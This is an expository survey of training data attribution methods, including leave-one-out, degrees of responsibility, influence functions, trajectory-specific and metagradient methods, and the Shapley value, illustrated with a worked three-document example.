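# Dividing responsibility for a model's behavior among interacting training examples

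## Training subsets, redundancy and complementarity

Training data attribution studies how a machine-learning model's behavior depends on its training data. When a language model repeats a private address or solves a problem nobody expected it to, its developers may want to know which documents are responsible. Attribution methods usually assign each document a score. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into three choices: the behavior to explain, the pieces of data to score, and the measure that connects the two.

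Holding a document responsible for a behavior usually means claiming that the model would have behaved differently if it had been trained without that document. This claim is clear when the document's effect does not depend on any other document. It is harder to interpret when two documents contain the same information, since removing either one alone changes nothing, or when a behavior requires both documents, since removing either one eliminates the whole behavior. In these cases, a document's effect depends on which others are present, and one number per document cannot fully capture that dependence.

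### Retraining on a subset

Let N be the full set of training data, divided into pieces. A *training unit* is any piece that receives a score. Deng and colleagues list possible units ranging from single tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) to individual examples, groups of examples and whole domains. A single study can use different units. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) scored individual patients in one medical experiment and 22 health centers in another.

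For any subset S of N, one can train a model on S alone and measure the result. The *value function* v assigns that measured outcome, v(S), to every subset. The outcome may be accuracy on a test set, the loss on one test example, or the probability of some behavior. The *marginal contribution* of unit i to a subset S that lacks it is the change in v when i joins:

v(S with i) − v(S)

A training set divided into d units has 2^d subsets. Twenty units give more than a million, so for realistic data nobody evaluates the function on every subset.

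The value function depends on the training set-up as well as the data. Ghorbani and Zou stress that a data point's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the data. Smaller training choices matter too. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on each of many subsets, always for 1,000 steps with 512 examples per step. For every nonempty subset, 102 of the 512 examples came from the removable units and 410 from background data that every model received. Adding a unit could therefore teach the model something new, but it also left fewer repetitions of the other units in the subset. Had they trained longer on larger subsets, they would have measured a different v. For the empty subset, they still trained the model on background data.

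Training is also random, so v(S) is random. Retraining on identical data gives a different model because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Deng and colleagues also list dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training) and floating-point rounding as causes. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores of three widely used attribution methods were inconsistent when only the shuffling of the data changed.

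Researchers usually obtain a definite value for v(S) by averaging over training runs. For a behavior that is either present or absent, v(S) is then the probability that a run on S produces it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction into its distance from this average and the variance of training itself. A better method can reduce only the first. Ilyas and Engstrom propose instead fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, which makes v deterministic. It then describes how one specific model would have turned out on other data. The two versions of v can disagree. Heidari and colleagues note that even a complete table of outcomes for one random seed does not give the expectation over seeds.

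Averaging over training runs can also hide an example's effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained many models on a small regression problem and looked for the most influential training example at one test input. The example whose removal most changed the distribution of predictions was different from the one whose removal most changed the average. Removing it shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. Someone concerned with reliability could reasonably choose that spread as the outcome to attribute.

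### A question that needs two facts

Suppose a model must name the home town of a novel's author. It can do so only if it has learned fact A, who wrote the novel, and fact B, that author's home town. Only documents A1 and A2 state fact A, and only document B states fact B. Let v be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

| Documents in training | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A1 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 |
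| B | 0 |
| A1, A2 | 0 |
| A1, B | 1 |
| A2, B | 1 |
| A1, A2, B | 1 |

The zeros and ones are an idealization, because a real model sometimes guesses right without the facts or fails to combine facts it has learned. Heidari and colleagues analyze the general form of this idealization, in which a model answers a query exactly when its training subset contains at least one unit for every required fact.

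They also built a task to resemble it. The model starts from a number and applies three additions in turn, modulo 31, such as going from 2 to 6 to 13 to 16. Each addition has its own symbol, and the model can learn a symbol's meaning only from units that teach it. In the smallest version, two units taught each required addition, and the researchers retrained the model on each of the 256 subsets of eight units. They measured the log probability of the correct final answer, which is continuous, whereas the outcome in the table above has only two values.

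### Redundancy and complementarity

Whether two units help or hinder each other shows in the *second difference*. For units i and j and a subset S that contains neither, it is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is the marginal contribution of i when j is present minus its marginal contribution when j is absent, and swapping i and j leaves the value unchanged. If it is negative, each unit adds less when the other is present, and the two are *redundant* in the context S. If it is positive, each adds more when the other is present, and they are *complementary* in S. If it is zero, neither affects what the other adds in S. These interpretations apply when a higher v means more of the behavior, and the signs reverse when v is a loss.

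Three documents make three pairs, and each pair has two contexts, one without the remaining document and one with it.

| Pair | Second difference without the remaining document | Second difference with it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0 | −1 |
| A1 and B | +1 | 0 |
| A2 and B | +1 | 0 |

A1 and A2 are redundant only when B is present. They state the same fact either way, but redundancy in this sense concerns the outcome, and without B the model cannot answer even if it has both copies. If the test question were simply who wrote the novel, A1 and A2 would be redundant with or without B. Similarly, A1 and B are complementary only when A2 is absent, because A2 also supplies fact A. Some later methods average second differences over contexts to get one number per pair, which loses the information about these conditions.

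Similarity of content alone is a poor guide to whether two examples are redundant or complementary. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the joint effect of two examples in classification. Under this formula, similar examples are redundant when their labels agree and complementary when their labels differ. For example, two near-identical images with the same label give the model much the same information, whereas different labels would help it locate the boundary between the classes.

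Measuring second differences precisely takes many training runs, because each one combines four random outcomes. Suppose the behavior appears in about half of the runs on each of the four subsets. With one independent run per subset, the estimated second difference has a standard deviation of 1, as large as any entry in the table. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 runs per subset, or 400 training runs for one pair in one context.

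### Writing v as a sum of products

Let a1, a2 and b equal 1 when the corresponding document is in the training set and 0 when it is not. The table of eight outcomes then reduces to one line:

v = a1·b + a2·b − a1·a2·b

The model answers correctly when trained on A1 and B, or on A2 and B. When all three documents are present, the first two terms count the same correct answer twice, so the last term subtracts one.

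Every value function has exactly one expansion of this kind, as Heidari and colleagues prove. The coefficient of the product for a set T is

c(T) = sum over all subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · v(R)

where |T| is the number of units in T. The uniqueness is easy to see by working upward from the smallest sets. The outcome for the empty set fixes the constant term. Given the constant, the outcome for each single unit fixes that unit's coefficient; given those, the outcome for each pair fixes the pair's coefficient, and so on. A coefficient is thus the part of v(T) that remains after one has added up the coefficients of all smaller subsets of T. For the three documents together the sum is 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −1.

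There is no term in a1, a2 or b alone because no document has an effect by itself. There is no a1·a2 term because two statements of fact A have no effect without fact B.

A1 and A2 interact even though the a1·a2 term is missing. A pair's coefficient is its second difference in the empty context, with no other data present. Its second difference in another context S is the sum of the coefficients of all products that contain both units and otherwise only members of S. For A1 and A2 in the presence of B, this gives 0 + (−1) = −1, as in the table. Marginal contributions follow by the same method. Factoring a1 out of the terms that contain it leaves b·(1 − a2), so A1 contributes 1 when B is present and A2 is absent, and 0 otherwise.

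### Copies and jointly necessary units

The running example mixes two simpler patterns. In one, k interchangeable copies each suffice for the behavior. Writing z1 to zk for their inclusion indicators,

v = 1 − (1 − z1)(1 − z2)···(1 − zk)

A copy contributes 1 when it is the only copy present and 0 otherwise. The second difference for any two copies is −1 when no other copy is present and 0 when at least one other copy is present. Removing the copies one after another has no effect until the last one is removed.

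The expansion of this function has a term for every nonempty set of copies, with coefficient +1 for sets of odd size and −1 for sets of even size, so ten copies produce 1,023 terms. For three copies, the expansion is z1 + z2 + z3 − z1·z2 − z1·z3 − z2·z3 + z1·z2·z3. The last term is positive because it corrects for the pair terms, which subtract too much, not because the three copies are complementary.

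In the opposite pattern all k units are necessary, and

v = z1·z2···zk

Here the expansion is a single term. A unit contributes 1 if all the others are present and 0 if any is missing. Two units are complementary, with a second difference of +1, only when the remaining k − 2 are present. If five documents are all necessary, an experimenter who tested pairs without the other three would find no interaction.

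Multiplying the two patterns gives the general case that Heidari and colleagues study. The product has one factor for each required fact, and each factor contains the interchangeable units that state that fact. The running example is b·[1 − (1 − a1)(1 − a2)].

### Removal, credit and selection

If v were additive, a constant plus a fixed amount for each unit, each unit would make the same marginal contribution to every subset. That one number could be used to predict the effect of removing the unit, measure its share of the result, and rank it for selection. When the expansion of v also contains products, a unit's marginal contribution can depend on which other units are in the subset, and these three uses may require different numbers.

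The effect of removing a group R of training examples is v(N) − v(N without R), and measuring it requires no theory of fairness. In the running example, removing A1 alone changes nothing, but removing B, or A1 and A2 together, eliminates the whole behavior. A thousand documents contain about 2.6 × 10^23 different groups of ten, which is too many to test each one and find the most influential. The usual shortcut is to score each document separately and take the ten with the highest scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) objects that this ranking ignores interactions and over-counts near-duplicates.

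Credit for the whole result, v(N) − v(no data) = 1, has to be divided among three documents, and v alone does not determine how. B could get all of it, because B is the only document whose removal alone changes the result. B could instead get a half, and A1 and A2 a quarter each, on the grounds that the two facts are equally necessary. Or each document could get a third. All three divisions add up to 1 and treat the two copies alike. No retraining experiment can show that one of them is correct, so choosing among them requires principles for dividing credit.

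Choosing which data to keep is an optimization problem whose solution is the subset of a given size with the highest v. With room for two documents, the best choice is B and either copy of fact A. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example how a reasonable division of credit can fail to identify the best subset. In the first case, three contributors each hold the data for a different third of the test questions. In the second, contributors 1 and 2 hold the same data, which covers two thirds of the questions, and contributor 3 covers the rest. The Shapley value, the best-known rule for sharing credit, gives each contributor one third in both cases. But if only two contributors can be kept, any pair is equally good in the first case, while in the second only a pair that includes contributor 3 covers every question.

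That division is a quite defensible way to pay people, but it doesn't tell the buyer which contributors duplicate one another, which the buyer needs to know. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the practical result in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*: duplicates, or examples from a single class, can all score similarly high and fill the selection together.

Researchers do not always say which of these questions a score is meant to answer. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends choosing the target quantity first, then separately deciding how to estimate it. Cherian's slides, *Data Attribution*, distinguish game-theoretic methods, which divide credit, from predictive methods, which forecast the outcome of training on other data. Their third category, corroborative attribution, covers tasks such as generating citations for a model's output.

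### From cooperative games to training data

The idea of sharing credit came to machine learning from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function that assigns a payoff to every coalition of them. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now called the Shapley value, which gives each player its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. In *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) trace its use in choosing input features to work from 2007, with the features as players and the model's performance as the payoff.

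Two papers in 2019 treated training data as the players in a cooperative game, and both were motivated by the problem of paying people for their data. Ghorbani and Zou imagined a thousand patients whose records train a model to diagnose heart disease, and asked how to compensate each of them. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, by Jia, Dao and colleagues, describes a data market they were building with a large American hospital. Patients would submit medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the payment would have to be divided among the patients.

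Their name for the problem, *data valuation*, is still used, although Deng and colleagues treat it as technically the same thing as data attribution. The commercial origin also influenced the mathematics. Jia and colleagues require the shares to add up to the value of the entire dataset, which is an obvious requirement for a payment scheme but a much less obvious one for an explanation of a model's behavior. Ghorbani and Zou compared the Shapley value with the *leave-one-out score*, a simpler measure without this requirement. It is the change in v when one unit is removed from the full data.

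## Leave-one-out: the effect of removing one example

The leave-one-out score, v(N) − v(N without i), is unit i's marginal contribution to all the other data. In the running example, A1 and A2 score 1 − 1 = 0 each, and B scores 1 − 0 = 1.

The scores also follow from the expansion v = a1·b + a2·b − a1·a2·b. A unit's score is the sum of the coefficients of the terms that contain it, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for A1 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for B. The sum of all units' scores therefore counts each two-unit term twice and each three-unit term three times. Here the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which happens to equal the whole result, but the two differ when the units are all interchangeable or all necessary. Two or more interchangeable copies score 0 each, so the total is 0 even though the behavior depends entirely on them. If k units are all necessary, each scores 1, so the total is k times the whole result.

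The leave-one-out score is exactly the right number when one unit is removed and everything else stays, as when an author withdraws a single document, because it is by definition the effect of retraining without that unit. Measuring it for every unit takes one run on all the data and one more run per unit, with that unit left out. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) treat whole training tasks as the units and count K + 1 runs for K tasks.

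The scores are misleading when used to plan more than one removal. Someone trimming the data might delete every document that scores 0, which in the running example would remove both A1 and A2 and eliminate the behavior. To avoid this, they would have to recompute the scores after every deletion, because A2's score rises from 0 to 1 once A1 is gone. Someone who instead wants to eliminate the behavior might not be able to tell from the scores which documents to delete. If B also had a copy, all four documents would score 0.

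### Overdetermination and degrees of responsibility

Leave-one-out has the same form as a philosophical test for causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the basic idea is to explain "c caused e" by the conditional "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". The standard difficulty for this test is *overdetermination*. For example, two fires merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have been enough. The house would still have burned if one of the fires had not occurred, so neither passes the test. A1 and A2 fail leave-one-out for the same reason, since either alone is enough to produce the behavior. Some philosophers conclude that only the two fires together are a cause, and others that each one is.

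Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, count each fire as a cause but let responsibility come in degrees. In their main example, an election, any one of the winner's six supporters could have reversed a 6–5 result. No single voter could have reversed an 11–0 result unless five others had also voted the other way. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of responsibility* as 1/(1 + m), where m is the smallest number of other changes that would make the result depend on this voter. Each supporter has degree 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election.

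For training data with a yes-or-no outcome, the changes are removals. The number m is the size of the smallest set R of other units such that the behavior persists when R is removed but disappears when i is removed too. If no such set exists, the degree is 0. A1 becomes decisive once A2 is removed, so m = 1 and its degree is 1/2. B is already decisive, so m = 0 and its degree is 1.

| Units | Leave-one-out score | Degree of responsibility |
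|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0 each | 1/2 each |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| k interchangeable copies (k at least 2) | 0 each | 1/k each |
| k necessary units | 1 each | 1 each |

Unlike the leave-one-out score, the degree distinguishes a redundant document from an irrelevant one. Chockler and Halpern also propose it as a measure of fault tolerance. If no component of a system has a degree above 1/3, the system survives any two simultaneous failures. Similarly, the smallest number of deletions that can eliminate a model's behavior is the reciprocal of the highest degree in the training set. If the highest degree is 1/4, that number is four.

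Degrees of responsibility are less satisfactory as a way of dividing credit. In the running example they add up to 2, one for each required fact, while the result to be shared is 1. Chockler and Halpern ask whether two people whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each responsible to degree 1/2, should pay $50 each, and they note that American legal practice sometimes does not use degrees of this kind. The definition also needs an outcome that either happens or does not. A continuous outcome such as accuracy therefore needs a threshold, and the degrees can change with the threshold chosen. Finding the smallest set R is a hard search problem in general, even when v is already known for every subset. With training data, each subset tried also requires a training run.

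A more basic objection concerns the number m. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the definition "admittedly a naive definition" and considers alternatives. Responsibility could fall as 1/2^m instead of 1/(1 + m), or some changes could count for more than others. It could also depend on how many different changes would make a unit decisive. In Halpern's example, one voter controls eight votes and may split them, a second voter controls three, and all eleven go to the winner. The second voter becomes decisive if the first moves three, four or five votes to the other side. The original definition gives the second voter a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and would still give 1/2 if that voter had one vote and the first had a thousand. Counting the ways to become decisive gives 3/8, because three of the first voter's eight possible changes make the second voter decisive.

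The same problem arises with documents. A document has degree 1/2 if removing one other document would make it decisive, whether any of ten others would do or only one particular other. Psychological evidence does not settle which version is better. Halpern cites one experiment in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the original definition does, and a later one in which they also took into account the number of ways to become decisive.

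Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believes about the facts. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that A2 is too garbled to teach the model anything. A1's degree of responsibility is 1 if A2 is too garbled and 1/2 if it is not, so A1's degree of blame is 3/4.

No rule based on v alone can take into account which of two sufficient examples came first. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first. They give Billy a degree of 0, because their causal model includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. Something similar may happen in training. If a model learns fact A from A1 and only later meets A2, one could reasonably hold that A1 alone taught it the fact, but the table of outcomes for the eight subsets is the same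 whichever example came first.

### Deriving the influence function

Removing each of a million examples in turn would require a million retrainings, each to measure a change that is usually tiny. An influence function estimates all these changes from one trained model by calculating how the model would respond to a slight change in each example's weight. The idea comes from robust statistics. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, date its revival in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang.

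Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the total loss L(θ), which is the sum of the losses ℓ_j(θ) of the individual examples plus any penalty on the parameters. Now multiply the loss of example i by a weight w. At w = 1 the example is fully present, and at w = 0 it is absent. Let θ(w) be the minimizer for weight w. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇L(θ(w)) + (w − 1)·∇ℓ_i(θ(w)) = 0

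Differentiating this equation with respect to w, and then setting w = 1, gives

H·θ′(1) + ∇ℓ_i(θ̂) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂. If H has an inverse, then

θ′(1) = −H⁻¹·∇ℓ_i(θ̂)

This is the exact rate at which the parameters move as the weight w changes. Removing the example lowers w from 1 to 0. If this rate stayed constant, the parameters would shift by H⁻¹·∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

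The remaining step is from parameters to outcome. Let f(θ) be the measured outcome, so that v(N) = f(θ̂). Approximating f by a straight line as well gives the influence estimate of the leave-one-out score:

v(N) − v(N without i) ≈ −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇ℓ_i(θ̂)

The gradient ∇ℓ_i measures how strongly example i's loss changes with the parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the total loss is flat. The gradient ∇f converts this shift into a change in the outcome. Papers that define the training loss as an average over n examples have an extra factor of 1/n.

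The derivation assumes that the losses are twice differentiable, that training has reached a minimum, and that the Hessian H is invertible there. Zhu and Cangelosi assume strict convexity, which makes the minimum unique. Neural networks usually break these conditions. Their losses are not convex, developers often stop training before it converges, and H may have zero or negative eigenvalues. Researchers then replace H with an invertible approximation, typically a Gauss–Newton matrix (built from first derivatives) plus a small multiple of the identity. This makes the formula usable, but the result is no longer the exact derivative.

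Influence estimates can predict the effect of leave-one-out retraining very accurately when the outcome is nearly linear in the weights. In a small binary classification experiment of this kind, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

The running example uses only weights of 0 and 1, but its formula also works for fractions. When all three documents are present, the slope of v with respect to a1 is b·(1 − a2) = 0, and the slope with respect to b is a1 + a2 − a1·a2 = 1. These slopes equal the leave-one-out scores exactly because the formula is linear in each weight separately, which is not true of most models.

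### Four copies of one observation

A model with a single parameter shows how the approximation goes wrong. The parameter θ is an estimate of a mean, the data are k copies of the observation y = 1, and a ridge penalty of strength 1 pulls the estimate toward zero. Training minimizes

k·(θ − 1)²/2 + θ²/2

Setting the derivative k·(θ − 1) + θ to zero gives θ̂ = k/(k + 1). This estimate, which we use as the outcome v, is 0.8 with four copies and 0.75 with three, so each of the four copies has a leave-one-out score of 0.05.

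The gradient of one copy's loss at θ̂ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, the Hessian is 4 + 1 = 5, and ∇f is 1, so the formula gives an influence estimate of 0.2/5 = 0.04.

The influence function underestimates the effect because the slope changes as the copy's weight falls from 1 to 0. If one copy has weight w and the other three have weight 1, the model's estimate is (3 + w)/(4 + w), with slope 1/(4 + w)². The slope rises from 0.04 at w = 1 to 0.0625 at w = 0. The actual effect, 0.05, is the average slope between these weights, but the influence function uses only the slope at w = 1.

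An error of a fifth is tolerable for one copy. The usual way to score a group is to add up its members' scores, and this produces much larger errors.

| Copies removed | Actual effect | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Most of the shortfall in the last row comes from removing examples one at a time, not from using the derivative. Even the exact leave-one-out scores account for only a quarter of the effect, because each measures the effect of removing one copy while its three duplicates remain. The shortfall grows with the number of copies. With 100, removing all of them lowers the estimate by 0.99, but the leave-one-out scores add up to about 0.01.

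Redundancy causes the opposite error when we add data. Starting from no copies, adding the first raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying that rise by four predicts that four copies will raise the estimate by 2, but they raise it by only 0.8. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes how adding up individual effects overestimates the benefit of adding near-duplicates and underestimates the effect of removing a group of similar examples.

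Most gradient-based methods nevertheless rely on such sums. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state the assumption behind the methods in *Bergson*, their open-source attribution library: the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

### One training run or the average of many

The derivation above compares two minimizers, one with the example and one without. But neural network training is random, so the effect of removing an example can vary between runs. A developer planning the next run needs the average effect over many runs, while someone investigating an existing model needs the effect on that one run, with its random choices held fixed.

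These two effects can differ widely. Suppose the model answers correctly in 90% of runs on all three documents and in 90% of runs without A1. The average effect of A1 is then zero, but the failures may occur for different random seeds in the two cases. If so, removing A1 turns a correct answer into a wrong one for one seed in ten, and does the reverse for another one in ten. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cautions that the effect of a removal on any single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". That is a reason to average when the question is about future models, but not when it is about a particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that perfect predictions for individual runs can be averaged to predict the mean perfectly, but knowing the mean does not give the individual effects.

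Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study how deleting an example from one step of a single training run changes the final loss when the starting parameters and all the other batches stay the same. They call this change *trajectory-specific leave-one-out* and credit the idea to Hara and colleagues (2019).

The effect of removing an example can depend on its position in training. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0 and is trained on two copies of y = 1 with the loss (θ − 1)²/2, using a learning rate of 0.5 for the first copy and 0.25 for the second. The parameter goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.625. Removing the first copy would lower the final value by 0.375, to 0.25, while removing the second would lower it by only 0.125, to 0.5, although the copies are identical. An influence function evaluated at the final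 parameters gives both copies the same score.

For larger models, Wang and colleagues estimate the change in test loss from removing example i at step s as

η_s · ∇ℓ_test(θ_T)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1}·H_{T−1}) ··· (I − η_{s+1}·H_{s+1}) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_s)

Here η_k is the learning rate at step k, H_k is the Hessian of that step's batch, I is the identity matrix, and θ_T are the final parameters. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the example's gradient when the model trained on it. The factors in parentheses then give what remains of the example's effect on the parameters after each later step, and the test gradient converts the remainder into a change in loss. In the two-step calculation, the Hessian is 1, so the second step multiplies the first copy's effect of 0.5 by 1 − 0.25, leaving 0.375.

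The same factors explain how later data can make an earlier example redundant. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing. If many similar documents follow, the model learns much the same things from them, and the early document's effect shrinks more than it would if few followed.

They also tracked how an example's average effect varied with its position in the training of a language model with 410 million parameters. The effect was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and gradually rose again toward the end. This pattern had a practical use, since selecting good data during only the first 4% of training or less achieved about half the improvement of selecting it throughout. An influence function computed from the final model alone could not have revealed the pattern.

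### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, also describes one run, but it gives each example a weight that applies wherever the example appears in training. With the random choices fixed, the weights determine the outcome. The gradient of the outcome with respect to these weights, evaluated where every weight is 1, is called the *metagradient*. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, MAGIC adds up the metagradient's entries for those examples.

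The REPLAY algorithm computes the metagradient exactly by working backward through training. It starts with the derivative of the outcome with respect to the final parameters. At each earlier step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the outcome through that update, then computes the derivative with respect to the parameters before the update. Each example's entry in the metagradient is the sum of its effects over all the steps that used it. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, explains that REPLAY saves occasional checkpoints and repeats the updates between them because storing every intermediate model would take too much space. One backward pass covers every training example but only one outcome. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a way to handle many outcomes together.

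MAGIC does not require training to converge, but the outcome must respond smoothly, so that doubling a small change in a weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training routines do not meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could restore smoothness by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The analysis then leaves out the effect of the data in those first steps.

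Even an exact derivative gives only a linear prediction of the effect of removing examples. In the ridge example, the exact slope for each copy is 0.04, so MAGIC would predict an effect of 0.16 for removing all four copies, but the actual effect is 0.8. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect for random removals of 1% of the data and became worse as they removed more. They attribute this decline to the curvature that a linear prediction leaves out.

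### Comparing distributions of models

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes how to average such derivatives over random data orders to answer questions about future models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the whole distribution of outcomes with and without an example. Their *distributional influence* can be the difference between the two means, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a continuous outcome, looking beyond the mean can reveal changes in spread, like the one in their regression problem. It adds nothing for a yes-or-no outcome, because the probability of "yes" determines the whole distribution.

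Their estimate doesn't require retraining without the example. They train several models on all the data and differentiate through each training run to find how the final parameters depend on the example's weight. Shifting each model's parameters by the predicted change gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would have produced.

They also prove a result that strengthens the theoretical justification for using influence functions in deep learning. If the learning rate decays suitably and training settles into a local minimum, then, under further technical conditions, the derivative through training approaches the influence function at that minimum, even if the loss is not convex. The two may still differ in directions where the loss is flat, but in a regression experiment on the strength of concrete this difference was negligible, and the two sets of predictions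 reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

This result appears to conflict with earlier reports that influence functions poorly predict the effects of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of models, so differences between a few retrained models are mostly due to chance, which also makes leave-one-out rankings unstable. Suppose a behavior appears in half of all runs and removing an example changes that rate by one percentage point. Measuring that change with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 20,000 independent runs with the example and 20,000 without it.

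## The Shapley value and its axioms

Leave-one-out measures what a unit adds when all the other data is already there. The Shapley value averages what the unit adds over every order in which the data could have arrived. Imagine adding the units to an empty training set one at a time, retraining after each addition, and crediting each unit with the change in v when it joins. With n units there are n! possible orders, and unit i's Shapley value is its average credit over all of them:

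φ_i = (1/n!) · sum over all orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of units that come before i in the order.

In the running example, the credit in each order goes to the document that first makes a correct answer possible.

| Order | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, B, A2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2, A1, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2, B, A1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A1, A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
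| B, A2, A1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

B earns the credit in every order that does not start with it. A1 earns it only when B comes first and A1 second.

Many orders put the same units ahead of i, so the formula can also run over subsets. If S has s members, there are s! ways to arrange them before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange the remaining units after it. This gives

φ_i = sum over all subsets S without i of [s!·(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

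With three documents, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single document and 1/3 for the pair. A1 makes a difference only when it joins B alone, so its value is 1/6. B makes a difference when it joins A1, A2 or both, so its value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3.

These weights average the marginal contributions within each subset size, then average over the n possible sizes. Very small subsets therefore count as much as nearly complete ones. The leave-one-out score is the only marginal contribution at its subset size, so its weight is 1/n, or one millionth in a dataset of a million documents.

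The Shapley value gives each of k units 1/k both when the units are interchangeable copies and when they are all necessary. The first unit to arrive gets all the credit if they are copies, and the last gets it if they are all necessary. Each unit is first in 1/k of the orders and last in 1/k of them. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two cases, because they are 0 for copies and 1 for necessary units.

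The Shapley value gives copies credit that leave-one-out misses. In the ridge model with four copies of one observation, adding the copies one at a time raises the estimate by 0.5, 0.167, 0.083 and 0.05. In a random ordering, each copy is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, so its Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.2. The four Shapley values add up to the full effect of 0.8, whereas the leave-one-out scores are 0.05 each and add up to only 0.2.

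### Four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four requirements, or axioms, at once.

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Null unit | A unit that never changes v, whatever subset it joins, scores 0 | A document with no effect in any context gets no credit |
| Symmetry | If i and j make the same marginal contribution to every subset that contains neither, they score the same | Exact copies get equal credit |
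| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of outcomes are the weighted sums of the scores for each outcome | Scores for average accuracy are the averages of the scores for single questions |
| Efficiency | The scores add up to v(N) − v(no data) | The units share the whole improvement over a model trained without them |

Papers often state the efficiency axiom as requiring the values to sum to v(N), which assumes that the outcome without data is zero. But if a two-class classifier starts at 50% accuracy and reaches 90%, the amount to share is 40 percentage points.

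A unit can have a leave-one-out score of 0 without being null. A1 scores 0 on leave-one-out, but it is not null because it makes a difference when A2 is missing. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) states a slightly stronger version of the axiom for null units, called the dummy axiom: a unit that adds the same amount c to every subset must score c.

Lloyd Shapley's original list had only three axioms (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). The first covered both null units and efficiency by requiring that the members of any group containing all the units that matter together receive the full value.

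### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The uniqueness proof uses the expansion of v into products. Take a value function with a single term, c times the product for a set T. Units outside T never change the outcome, so they score 0 by the null axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they all score the same by symmetry. Their scores add up to c by efficiency, so each member scores c/|T|.

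Every value function is a sum of such terms plus a constant, and the constant earns nobody credit. Linearity then settles the scores for every v:

φ_i = sum over all sets T that contain i of c(T)/|T|

At most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the average over orders does. In any one order, the credits add up to v(N) − v(no data) because each step starts where the previous one ended. The other three axioms follow directly from the formula.

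The running example expands to a1·b + a2·b − a1·a2·b. A1 gets half of the first term and a third of the last, for a total of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. B gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Leave-one-out uses the same coefficients but gives every member of a term the whole coefficient instead of a share.

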